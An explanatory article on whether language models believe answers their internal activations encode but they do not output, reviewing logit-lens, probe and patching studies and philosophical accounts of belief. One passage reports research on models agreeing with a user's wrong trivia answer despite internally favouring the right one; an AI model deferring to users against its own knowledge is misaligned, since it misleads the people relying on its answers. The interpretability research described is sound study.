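# Whether language models believe what they internally represent but do not output

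## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Between the prompt and the prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers who record these numbers sometimes find the right answer to a question in them even though the model goes on to give a wrong one. One interpretation is that the model believes the right answer but fails to express it. Another is that the network holds some information about the answer, but nothing in it amounts to a belief. Which interpretation is right depends partly on experimental results and partly on what a belief is.

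In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested language models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Over a large set of words, the base Qwen and Gemma models (open-weight models from Alibaba and Google) mostly answered "1" whatever the true count was, but classifiers could usually recover the true count from the models' internal activations. In a hypothetical case, a model might answer 1 for "distribution" while a small classifier that reads its middle layers recovers the correct count, 3. The question is whether that model believes that "distribution" has three i's.

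### From prompt to prediction

The model never receives the letters of a word. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the cuts differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). So any information a model has about the spelling of "distribution" comes from its training, not from the prompt.

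Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. An encoded answer is one that a researcher can decode from activations, whether or not the model outputs it.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. A layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and if h₀ is the token's initial vector, the stream after layer ℓ is

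h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ).

Attention carries information only from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, and much factual recall seems to happen in MLPs. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information written by one layer persists until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) and MLP neurons do this by reading part of the stream and writing back its negative.

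Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's vector at the last position. Anything the model computes about the word "distribution" at that word's position, including a correct letter count, can therefore affect the answer only if attention moves it to the end of the prompt.

At the end, a matrix (the unembedding) turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. "Output" can therefore mean the final probabilities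 or the text sampled from them, which may not consist of the most probable tokens.

### Reading the intermediate states

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if it were the final state, and lists the tokens that score highest. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer, assuming nothing more is added to the stream.

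Here is how it might look for the letter count, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens.

| | "1" | "2" | "3" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits before the last layer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Probabilities before the last layer | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| What the last layer adds | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Final logits | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Final probabilities | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Through the lens, the state before the last layer favours the right answer, "3", but after the last layer the model favours "1". This is an example of suppression, in which later parts of the network lower the probability of the correct answer after earlier parts had favoured or encoded it. The word can mislead because it suggests that something pushes the right answer down. In this example, most of the drop comes from the last layer raising the score of "1". If it had added 1.5 to that score and left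 the score of "3" alone, the probability of "3" would still have dropped from 0.55 to about 0.25.

The final logits are a linear function of the summed layer outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each layer or head contributes to each logit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method direct logit attribution. Real models complicate the calculation by rescaling the vector before the unembedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the rescaling as roughly a constant factor for any given input, which keeps the sums usable as an approximation.

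The logit lens can also fail at early layers, because they may not use the same directions for words as the last layer does. On one passage, it produced nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) got sensible readings by learning a correction for each layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a middle state would alter later final-layer states on average. Its inventors interpret the top tokens as those the model is "poised to verbalize", as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) puts it. That phrase describes words the model is ready to produce, not statements it takes to be true.

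A probe is a separate small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations with known labels. It does not depend on the model's vocabulary. For a yes-or-no label, the standard probe is logistic regression, which multiplies the activation by a learned list of weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. An answer probe predicts the answer itself, such as the count 3, while a truth probe predicts whether a given sentence, such as "There are three i's in 'distribution'", is true. Success with an answer probe does not imply success with a truth probe.

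Researchers usually score truth probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Because only the order of the scores matters, researchers can use AUROC to compare a probe with the model's own output probabilities even when the two are on different scales.

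### Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

A probe's success shows that activations correlate with the answer, but Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such correlations are easy to find. To find out whether the rest of the network depends on the information, researchers change something inside the network and observe the output.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues give the model a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a prompt about the Colosseum. When they copy one middle-layer vector from the first run into the second, the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to push the model towards some output.

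Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, show why this extra step is useful. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A lens finds "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. When they swapped Texas for California at "Dallas", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Across many similar questions, such swaps could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. The state was just as readable at the end of the prompt, but the model did not use it there, a difference that the lens readings alone could not have shown.

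Failed interventions are harder to interpret. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a model had near-perfect internal representations, but mechanistic methods, including steering, could not correct its errors. An edit can fail because the model doesn't use the representation, or because the edit points in the wrong direction. When Zahedi and colleagues tried to swap words in antonym and translation prompts along a lens direction, they succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. Copying in the whole vector from another prompt worked in 80 to 88 percent of cases, so the model was using information in the vector that the narrower edit missed.

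### Three ways of not outputting an answer

In the invented example, "3" has a probability of 0.17. Another token is more probable, so an experimenter who always takes the most probable token will record a wrong answer. The model fails to output "3" only in the weakest sense, which is the sense that applies in the letter-counting work.

In a stronger sense, a model does not output an answer if the answer never appears when the model is sampled repeatedly. "3" would not qualify, because at a probability of 0.17 it appears at least once in ten independent samples about 85 percent of the time. Whether an answer qualifies also depends on the number of samples. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a better than one-in-three chance of not appearing in a thousand samples.

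The last sense concerns whole texts. Many models write out reasoning before they reply, and an answer may be missing from both the reply and the visible reasoning. An answer that the model never writes has to be distinguished from one that it writes later. Zahedi and colleagues used a step-by-step prompt and examined the residual stream before any reasoning had appeared. The correct answer was already the top word for 89 to 92 percent of retrieval questions and 39 to 63 percent of questions that needed several steps, compared with at most 5 percent for distractors. But they studied only questions that the model answers correctly, so the model did output those answers later. *What do your logits know?* cites a better example of information that is left out entirely, in which lens readings contained facts that the model had explicit instructions not to reveal.

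The difference between these senses matters because only some of them resemble ordinary uncertainty. A right answer that ranks second, with a probability of 0.17, looks much like ordinary uncertainty. It is more surprising when the right answer is easy to decode from the model's internal representations but never appears in a thousand samples.

### What a belief would be

Philosophers use "believe" to mean, roughly, take something to be the case or regard it as true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it. Beliefs can be mundane and require no reflection, such as a person's belief that they have a head. What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and what an English sentence shares with its German translation. Belief is one propositional attitude, or stance that a subject can take towards a proposition. Others include doubting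 the proposition, hoping that it is true, and supposing it for the sake of argument.

This requires more than a "3" that can be read from the model's internal state, because a number is not a proposition. The relevant proposition is that "distribution" contains three i's, and even a state with exactly that content might be a supposition rather than a belief. Chalmers illustrates the general point by noting that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system does not tell you whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

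An output probability may also differ from a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. A person with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. The 0.17 in the table is the probability that the next token is "3". In a plain question-and-answer setting, that probability might be close to a credence that the answer is 3. But if the prompt were a story about a careless schoolchild filling in a worksheet, a good predictor of text should give wrong counts a high probability, whatever else it represents.

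Beliefs can also be dispositional or occurrent. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This belief is dispositional, meaning that the person has it without thinking about it and can call on it. It becomes occurrent when the person actively judges that Paris is the capital. Chalmers suggests that, roughly, a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights, the parameters that stay fixed after training.

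On that translation, a classifier that recovers 3 from the middle layers is evidence about an occurrent state, which the model is in while it processes this one prompt. It is much weaker evidence of a standing belief. A person who has never counted the i's in "distribution" but could do it in a second does not obviously believe beforehand that there are three; perhaps they are only disposed to form the belief when asked. Similarly, the model's weights may only dispose it to compute the count when prompted. Occurrent and standing states can also conflict. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel argues that this person's judgment in the moment differs from their dispositional belief.

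### The argument for belief

The case for saying that the model believes the right answer needs four premises.

1. When the model answers wrongly, an internal state carries the right answer.
2. That state represents the answer as true and does not merely correlate with it.
3. The state plays enough of the role of belief.
4. The wrong output is a failure of expression, not a sign that belief is absent.

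So the model believes the right answer.

Premise 1 is the most clearly empirical premise, and probes and lenses provide direct evidence about it. Whether it holds can vary by model and by kind of question, so the argument has to be made separately for each case.

An accurate probe can make premise 2 seem better supported than it is. Suppose the residual stream encodes that "distribution" has an i in second, sixth and tenth place, but nothing in the network ever adds these up. A linear probe could do the adding itself and output 3, the correct count, even though the model never computed it. Even a count that the model did compute might be a by-product that no later layer treats as correct. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for a mechanism by which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to output.

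How much premise 3 requires depends on the theory of belief. Some philosophers think a belief is mainly an internal representation that is available for inference and action. Others think it is a pattern of dispositions, and others think a system believes whatever best explains its behaviour when attributed to it. A count that affects only one prediction might qualify as a belief under a lenient version of the first view, but under hardly any version of the other two.

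Premise 4 is about the wrong answer itself. A person who has counted three i's but says "one" by a slip of the tongue will usually correct it when asked again, which is a large part of why we call it a slip. A model that answers 1 however the question is phrased doesn't correct itself in this way. On any account that ties belief to what the believer would say and do, its consistent wrong answer is evidence against its believing that there are three i's, as well as a failure to say so.

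## Right answers overridden inside a single pass

The strongest version of the first premise in the argument for belief is that the network computes the right answer and its later layers then suppress it, within one pass from prompt to next token. The idea goes back at least to July 2023, when Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt conjectured in *Overthinking the Truth* that a model shown misleading examples "knows the right answer, but imitates and says the wrong answer". Several papers from 2026 report something similar in much simpler tasks, such as counting letters. They make a good case that the right answer is often decodable from the model's internal states, but it is much less clear that the right answer ever ranked above the wrong one during the pass.

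### Three ways to lose an answer

A model can represent the right answer internally and still not output it, for at least three reasons. The answer may stay at an earlier position and never reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. It may reach the end but lose to a habitual answer whose score later layers raise, even though the right answer's score stays the same. Or a later component may lower the right answer's score.

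The difference between outweighing and reducing is easy to miss in measurements. For a right answer r and a wrong answer w with logits z_r and z_w,

log(P(w) / P(r)) = z_w − z_r.

A layer that changes the two logits by Δz_w and Δz_r moves this quantity by Δz_w − Δz_r. In the invented letter-count example, the last layer added 1.5 to "1" and took 0.5 from "3", a total shift of 2.0. A researcher can't tell from the shift alone how much each logit moved. Logits also have no natural zero, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. So saying that the last layer lowered "3" is only meaningful relative to other tokens, such as "2".

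Of these three cases, a model comes closest to having the answer and failing to express it when the answer is ahead partway through the pass and the model then actively suppresses it. An answer that loses to a stronger habit looks more like ordinary uncertainty, and an answer that never reaches the stage where the output is chosen was never a candidate.

### Letter counting in twelve models

Datta and colleagues published their letter-counting study in April 2026. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from 2024: Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion, and Meta's Llama with 3 and 8 billion. They generated 10,000 prompts in which the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and took the most probable next token as the model's answer.

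Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The base Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts. The base Qwen and Gemma models almost always answered "1", which also scores about 33 percent on a balanced set. Most of the instruction-tuned versions alternated between "1" and "2" and reached about 40 percent.

The researchers then trained a linear answer probe for each letter at each layer. For each letter, they took a thousand Wiktionary words for each count, from zero up to the highest count for which they could find a thousand. No test word had appeared in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes that predicted the count within a single token did best, with over 90 percent accuracy in the first layers. Probes that predicted the whole word's count from its last token were over 80 percent accurate in most layers, across the models. At the last token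 of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B predicts its answer, accuracy stayed below 80 percent.

Datta and colleagues report that the correct count was decodable whether or not the model answered correctly. The accuracies almost guarantee this. If the output is right on a third of prompts and the probe on more than 80 percent, then on nearly half of all prompts the probe must be right while the output is wrong. (The calculation is rough, because the probes and the model were not scored on the same set of words.)

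To find where the model loses the correct answer, they applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each step, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the next-to-last layer's MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at the last layer's MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the growth came from the last layer's MLP, which added 7.5 points, while the last layer's attention heads added 0.2. The researchers call these components "negative circuits".

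They also patched activations between prompts with different right answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". No single attention layer stood out as carrying the count to the end of the prompt; many layers had small effects of under 5 percent. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B worked against the right answer, with an effect of 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two prompts. Datta and colleagues cite this head as support for suppression in the final layer, although they label it as being in layer 32 of 36.

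### What the probes may be reading

Researchers often check a probe with a control task, in which they give words random labels and test whether the same kind of probe can learn them. If it can, its success on the real labels may come from memorisation. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. They argue that these were unnecessary because a probe that had memorised its training words would not help on new ones. That is a fair answer to the worry about memorisation, but it does not show what information the probe picks up.

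The model may encode a word's spelling, including the number of i's in "distribution", whatever the prompt asks. If the probe for i's still worked when the prompt asked about the t's in "distribution", its success would not be evidence that the model counted anything in reply to the question. The study did not test this. In its prompts for base models, the letter comes before the word, so a model could in principle have begun counting by the time it reaches the word. But the single-token probes did best in the first layers, before the network had done much with the question, so spelling is the more likely source.

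Probes can also use regularities in words to predict letter counts. Longer words contain more of most letters, and any word that ends in "-tion" has at least one i. Testing on new words does not remove these clues. Some letters are also easier than others. For a rare letter, there may be too few words with two or more, so the probe only has to choose between zero and one. The average accuracy mixes these easy cases with harder ones.

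The abstract's claim that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally" could mean that the activations hold enough about spelling for a linear classifier to work out the count. It could also mean that the network itself adds up the letters, or that it adds them up because the prompt asked and the total then competes to be the answer. The probes at the word support the first reading. The probes at the end of the prompt are less accurate, but they show that some information related to the count gets there. They don't show that this information is a total. In an appendix, Datta and colleagues conclude that the models are "not attempting to perform genuine counting", which is compatible with the first reading and hard to reconcile with the third.

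The same doubt applies even more strongly to *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, May 2026). Venkatesh asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Yet a linear probe on Llama-3.2-1B recovered the length of the list with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. R² is the share of variation in the true counts that the probe's predictions explain. Around layers 8 to 11, the probe was off by a tenth to a quarter of an item on average.

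But Venkatesh trained and tested the probe on just 13 prompts, which differed only in the number of apples they contained, from 3 to 15. Each extra apple made the prompt one token longer, so anything in the activations that tracks prompt length would predict the count perfectly. A model that processes text in order needs to track position anyway. A better test would vary the length of the instructions separately from the length of the list.

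### Was the right answer ever ahead?

A gap that widens in the last layers does not show that the correct count ever led. Datta and colleagues chose prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end of the network. If the early layers favour no count, the gap has to open somewhere. The figures also fit the habitual answer outweighing the correct count at least as well as they fit the last layer reducing the correct count's probability. The paper reports that the last layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30 percent in Qwen and 7 percent in Llama. If those are percentage points on the same prompts, the rise is nearly as large as Llama's gap and larger than Qwen's, which would mean that Qwen's last layer also raised the probability of the correct count. This is a guess, because the paper does not report the two probabilities separately.

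It would help to test cases the model gets right. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" for almost every word, so when the true count is 1, the same push towards "1" presumably helps the correct answer. A component that does this is biased towards "1", and it suppresses the correct answer only when the true count is a different number.

The patching results do not settle the matter either. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model scored the correct count above the average of the two main rival answers on the prompt supplying the activations. The results therefore show what components do when the model leans toward the correct count, and provide little evidence about its errors.

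Venkatesh tracked the answer more closely, using the logit lens to read the leading number before and after each sublayer. In all three failing models, an MLP at about 85 to 93 percent of the network's depth set the wrong answer. For a list of ten in Llama-3.2-1B, this MLP replaced one wrong number with another. The leading number before it was "12", as it was for every list length tested from 8 to 15. The right token, "10", was among the top five at that point and after it. When Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero, the model still never output "10" for a list of ten. For a list of eight, where the model's usual "8" happens to be right, this changed the answer to "7".

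Llama-3.2-3B is a better candidate because "10" did lead before the decisive MLP, at layer 26, and "14" led after it. Venkatesh also replaced that MLP's output with its average output on prompts that listed different words.

| Apples in the list | Leading number before the MLP | Leading number after it | Answer with the MLP's output replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
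| 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

"10" led for lists of ten, eleven and twelve alike, so its lead at ten may be a coincidence. In the last column, where the MLP's usual output was gone, the answers were within one of the correct length. This suggests that some information about the list's length had reached the last position but was overridden by the model's tendency to answer 14. Setting the output to zero worked less well, with the model answering 8, 14, 10 and 14 for the same four lists.

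Simple changes to the prompt also corrected the error. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them instead of spaces, and when Venkatesh rephrased the question in certain ways. The same MLP favoured the wrong answer by 1.75 logits with spaces but the right answer by about 4.1 with commas, so it doesn't consistently work against correct counts. Llama-3.2-1B still answered wrongly with every separator.

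### Answers that arrive late or not at all

In the letter-counting account, the right answer is present early and disappears late. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, February 2026) found nearly the opposite order when a model has to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. The prompts assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, repeat the wrong value in hundreds of tokens of filler, and then ask for the first key's value. With about 50 possible values, guessing would succeed about 2 percent of the time.

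With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20 percent of trials. Karim and colleagues examined the errors in which the model named a wrong value from the list. A probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 74 percent of these errors, compared with 8 percent for a probe on the middle layer. At the position where the model answers, the right value therefore became decodable only in the later layers, and a competing value still outweighed it.

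In harder versions, much less information about the correct answer was present. With 512 tokens of filler, the model got nothing right, and the last-layer probe's accuracy on errors fell to 39 percent. In a variant that assigned three values in turn to one key and asked for the first, the probe's accuracy on errors was 35 percent at the shorter distance and 12 percent at the longer one. Twelve percent is above chance, but for most of these errors there is no evidence that a usable answer reached the end of the prompt. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. This improvement is consistent with the model having failed to carry the value across a long prompt, but the repetition also puts fresh copies of the answer close to the question.

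Karim and colleagues also conclude from patching that late attention layers restore the right value and late MLPs corrupt it. The claim about MLPs needs care, because they copied activations from successful runs into failing ones. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying in the last layer's MLP output moved the score 3.3 logits away from the right value. Only rescaling and the unembedding follow that MLP, so the result means that it supported the right value less in the successful run than in the failing one. That difference can't explain why the failing run failed. The MLP may lower the score of whichever answer is ahead, and the Qwen head in the letter-counting study, which also worked against an answer the model favoured, may do the same.

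### Habits copied from the prompt

The wrong answers described so far come mostly from habits the model already had or from distractors in filler text. Halawi and colleagues created the habit deliberately by giving models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels, such as positive reviews marked negative, and then a new item to classify. They tested 11 models, from 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets, and read each layer with the logit lens.

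Accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and incorrect examples, then diverged at what the researchers call a critical layer, around layer 14 of 28 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. From there, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. The full model scored 65.5 percent with correct examples and 37.4 percent with incorrect ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised the score with incorrect examples to 47.7 percent, which recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

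This is stronger evidence than a probe can give because, as Halawi and colleagues explain, the logit lens finds an answer only along directions the model itself uses to produce words, while a probe can find one along any direction in the activations. They also corrected for each model's general preference for particular labels, so that preference could not be mistaken for accuracy.

They traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads, which attend to earlier examples similar to the current item and copy their labels. Removing five such heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9 percent of the gap between correct and incorrect examples. These heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, mainly, it seems, by promoting the label they copy. So a right answer does sometimes lead in the middle of the network, but a wrong answer later overtakes it.

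It is also debatable whether the final output is a mistake. Forty examples that call positive reviews negative are good evidence that the next label will follow the same pattern, and the model is trained to predict the next token. The middle layers may reflect what "positive" usually means, and the later ones what it means in this prompt. Halawi and colleagues found that the usual meaning matters, since stopping early no longer beat chance when they replaced the labels of one sentiment dataset with "A" and "B". But a person who plays along with a game of opposites is not failing to express a belief, and the same may be true of the model.

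*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, May 2026) reports what looks like a much cleaner override. All eight in-context examples were labeled "cat", and the test item described a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0 and 12 percent. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly 100 percent of items at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14.

However, every scored item was a dog, so a constant lean towards "dog" in the middle layers would also produce 100 percent. The comparison prompts, which had balanced labels, make such a lean more plausible. The middle layers also scored nearly 100 percent on these prompts, and the output then fell to 49 percent, even though the examples were not weighted towards "cat". A lens reading on descriptions of cats would show whether the middle layers could tell the animals apart. Liu's explanation is again one of promotion,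 in which the responsible heads in Pythia-1B boost whatever labels the examples contain. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models gave those words 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent.

### Ordinary errors and larger models

On plain factual questions, without misleading examples or filler, the evidence suggests that right and wrong answers compete from the start. In June 2026, Rana's *The Shape of Wisdom* followed four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters through 2,256 such questions. For each possible answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged a model's internal states across the questions it answered that way. Between 47 and 71 percent of the way through the network, the model's state on a question abruptly moved close to the average for the answer it was going to give, right or wrong. On some of the questions it got wrong, the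 model picked the right option when shown a list. For these questions, the right answer was typically the nearest or second-nearest at the same layer, where the model's answer first became readable. There was no sign that a later layer had overturned the right answer.

Few tests have been done on larger models, and their results conflict. Datta and colleagues saw the same late pattern in their 7 to 9 billion parameter models as in the smaller ones. But in Venkatesh's study, the two largest models, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, counted ten apples correctly and showed no late switch to a wrong number.

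Llama-3.1-70B is the largest model in which anyone in this group looked for an override. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used trivia questions in which the user asserts a wrong answer, and compared logit-lens readings from trials where the model agreed with the user and trials where it did not. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two sets of trials peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers and fell to less than half that size by the last layer. Mistral-7B showed a similar late decline, but in Llama-3.1-70B the difference was largest at the last layer. Pandey suggests that the large model still has an override, spread over many components, but the lens result is equally compatible with there being no override. Even the peak in the small models does not show that the right answer was ahead on the trials where the model agreed with the user,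 because it only measures a difference between the two sets of trials.

Large changes in the late layers may be normal. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a paper from May 2026, found that the answer's probability often rises sharply near the final layers, and that this rise was more pronounced in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model than in its 7-billion-parameter counterpart. If late layers play a large part in determining the answer, whether right or wrong, then a wrong answer emerging there is weak evidence that it replaced a right one.

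## Knowledge a model can recognise or notice but does not state

A model that answers a question wrongly may still pick the right answer from a list. It may also correct a false claim in one conversation and repeat it in another. In such cases, the evidence that the model has the right answer comes from a different pass, with a different prompt. This evidence is easier to collect, since some of it needs only the model's replies, but it reveals less about what the model was representing when it answered wrongly.

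### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure what a model knows about a question by how well it ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

For a single question this is the AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure. A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which an internal score beats the best external one.

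Two of the three external scores are based on the probability that the model generates the answer, one of them adjusted for length. The third is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on the model's state after it has processed both the question and a proposed answer.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Excluding Stellantis, one of the wrong answers scored, there are two correct answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

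| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Internal probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

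Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but below "BMW", and it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of the wrong answers. Two of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so K is 2/6. The probe orders every pair correctly, so its K is 1. But it gives both correct answers a probability below one half, so if it were used as a classifier, it would label all five answers as wrong. A perfect K shows that the correct answers score higher than the wrong ones, but not that they are represented as true.

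The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer from their dataset if it had not come up. Another language model graded the answers. The probe's average K exceeded the best external average K by 14 percent in Llama-3-8B, 48 percent in Mistral-7B and 57 percent in Gemma-2-9B, an average of 40 percent. These figures are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40 percent. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap in Qwen3-32B was 12.5 percent.

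For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 7.2 percent of all questions, or roughly one in eight of those without a correct sample, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. The fewer different wrong answers the samples contained, the more likely this was to happen by chance. If there were only ten, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in eleven. For obscure authors and spouses there were probably many more than ten, in which case chance explains little of the result.

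The probe is also unreliable. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy was 23.7 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for always taking the most probable token. The samples included at least one correct answer for 44.3 percent of the questions. So on about a fifth of all questions, the model had generated a correct answer but the probe ranked a wrong one highest.

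### Recognising an answer when shown it

The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers, so it could have learned the facts from those answers instead of reading them from Gemma. They guarded against this by keeping every person, company and work in the test questions out of the training questions. The probe's information about the Volvo B58 therefore comes from Gemma. However, training determined which combination of Gemma's activations the probe reads, and the experiment does not show that Gemma's later layers read the same combination.

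A bigger problem for the argument for belief is that the probe is applied to prompts that already contain the proposed answer. The state it scores for "Volvo Buses" exists only because "Volvo Buses" is in the prompt. When Gemma answers "BMW", it is processing a different prompt, so Premise 1, that some state in that pass carries the right answer, may be false. Someone who can't recall their old headteacher's name but can pick it from a list has something stored, yet it would be odd to say that the name was in their mind while they were failing to recall it. Similarly, the ranking results are better evidence about what Gemma's weights dispose it to recognise than about an occurrent state.

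One external score comes from asking the model to judge whether an answer is "True". The model, like the probe, has then seen the answer, and this score beat both generation scores in every setting. In Llama, it came close to the probe. So when asked, Llama can correctly rank most of what the probe can, and the knowledge is "hidden" mainly in the sense that the model doesn't produce the answer on its own. Mistral and Gemma have larger gaps that asking does not close.

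Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same kind of difference without probes, which let them include commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the preceding part of the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without any article text. Two of the four were reverse questions. For example, if the article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

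Some of that difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. A model that passed each test 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would count as storing 99.75 percent of the facts but knowing only 81 percent. Real successes are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

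The results on reverse questions don't have this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when questions followed the article's direction and 74 percent when they reversed it. When the questions offered four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it. They suggest that models may often be able to retrieve seemingly hidden knowledge when given the right prompt.

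When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not recalled, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts that were not stored. Recalling these facts should not require a chain of inference. The recovery is better evidence for something like a standing belief than a probe result, because the model retrieves the answer and outputs it.

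### Giving the model the first token

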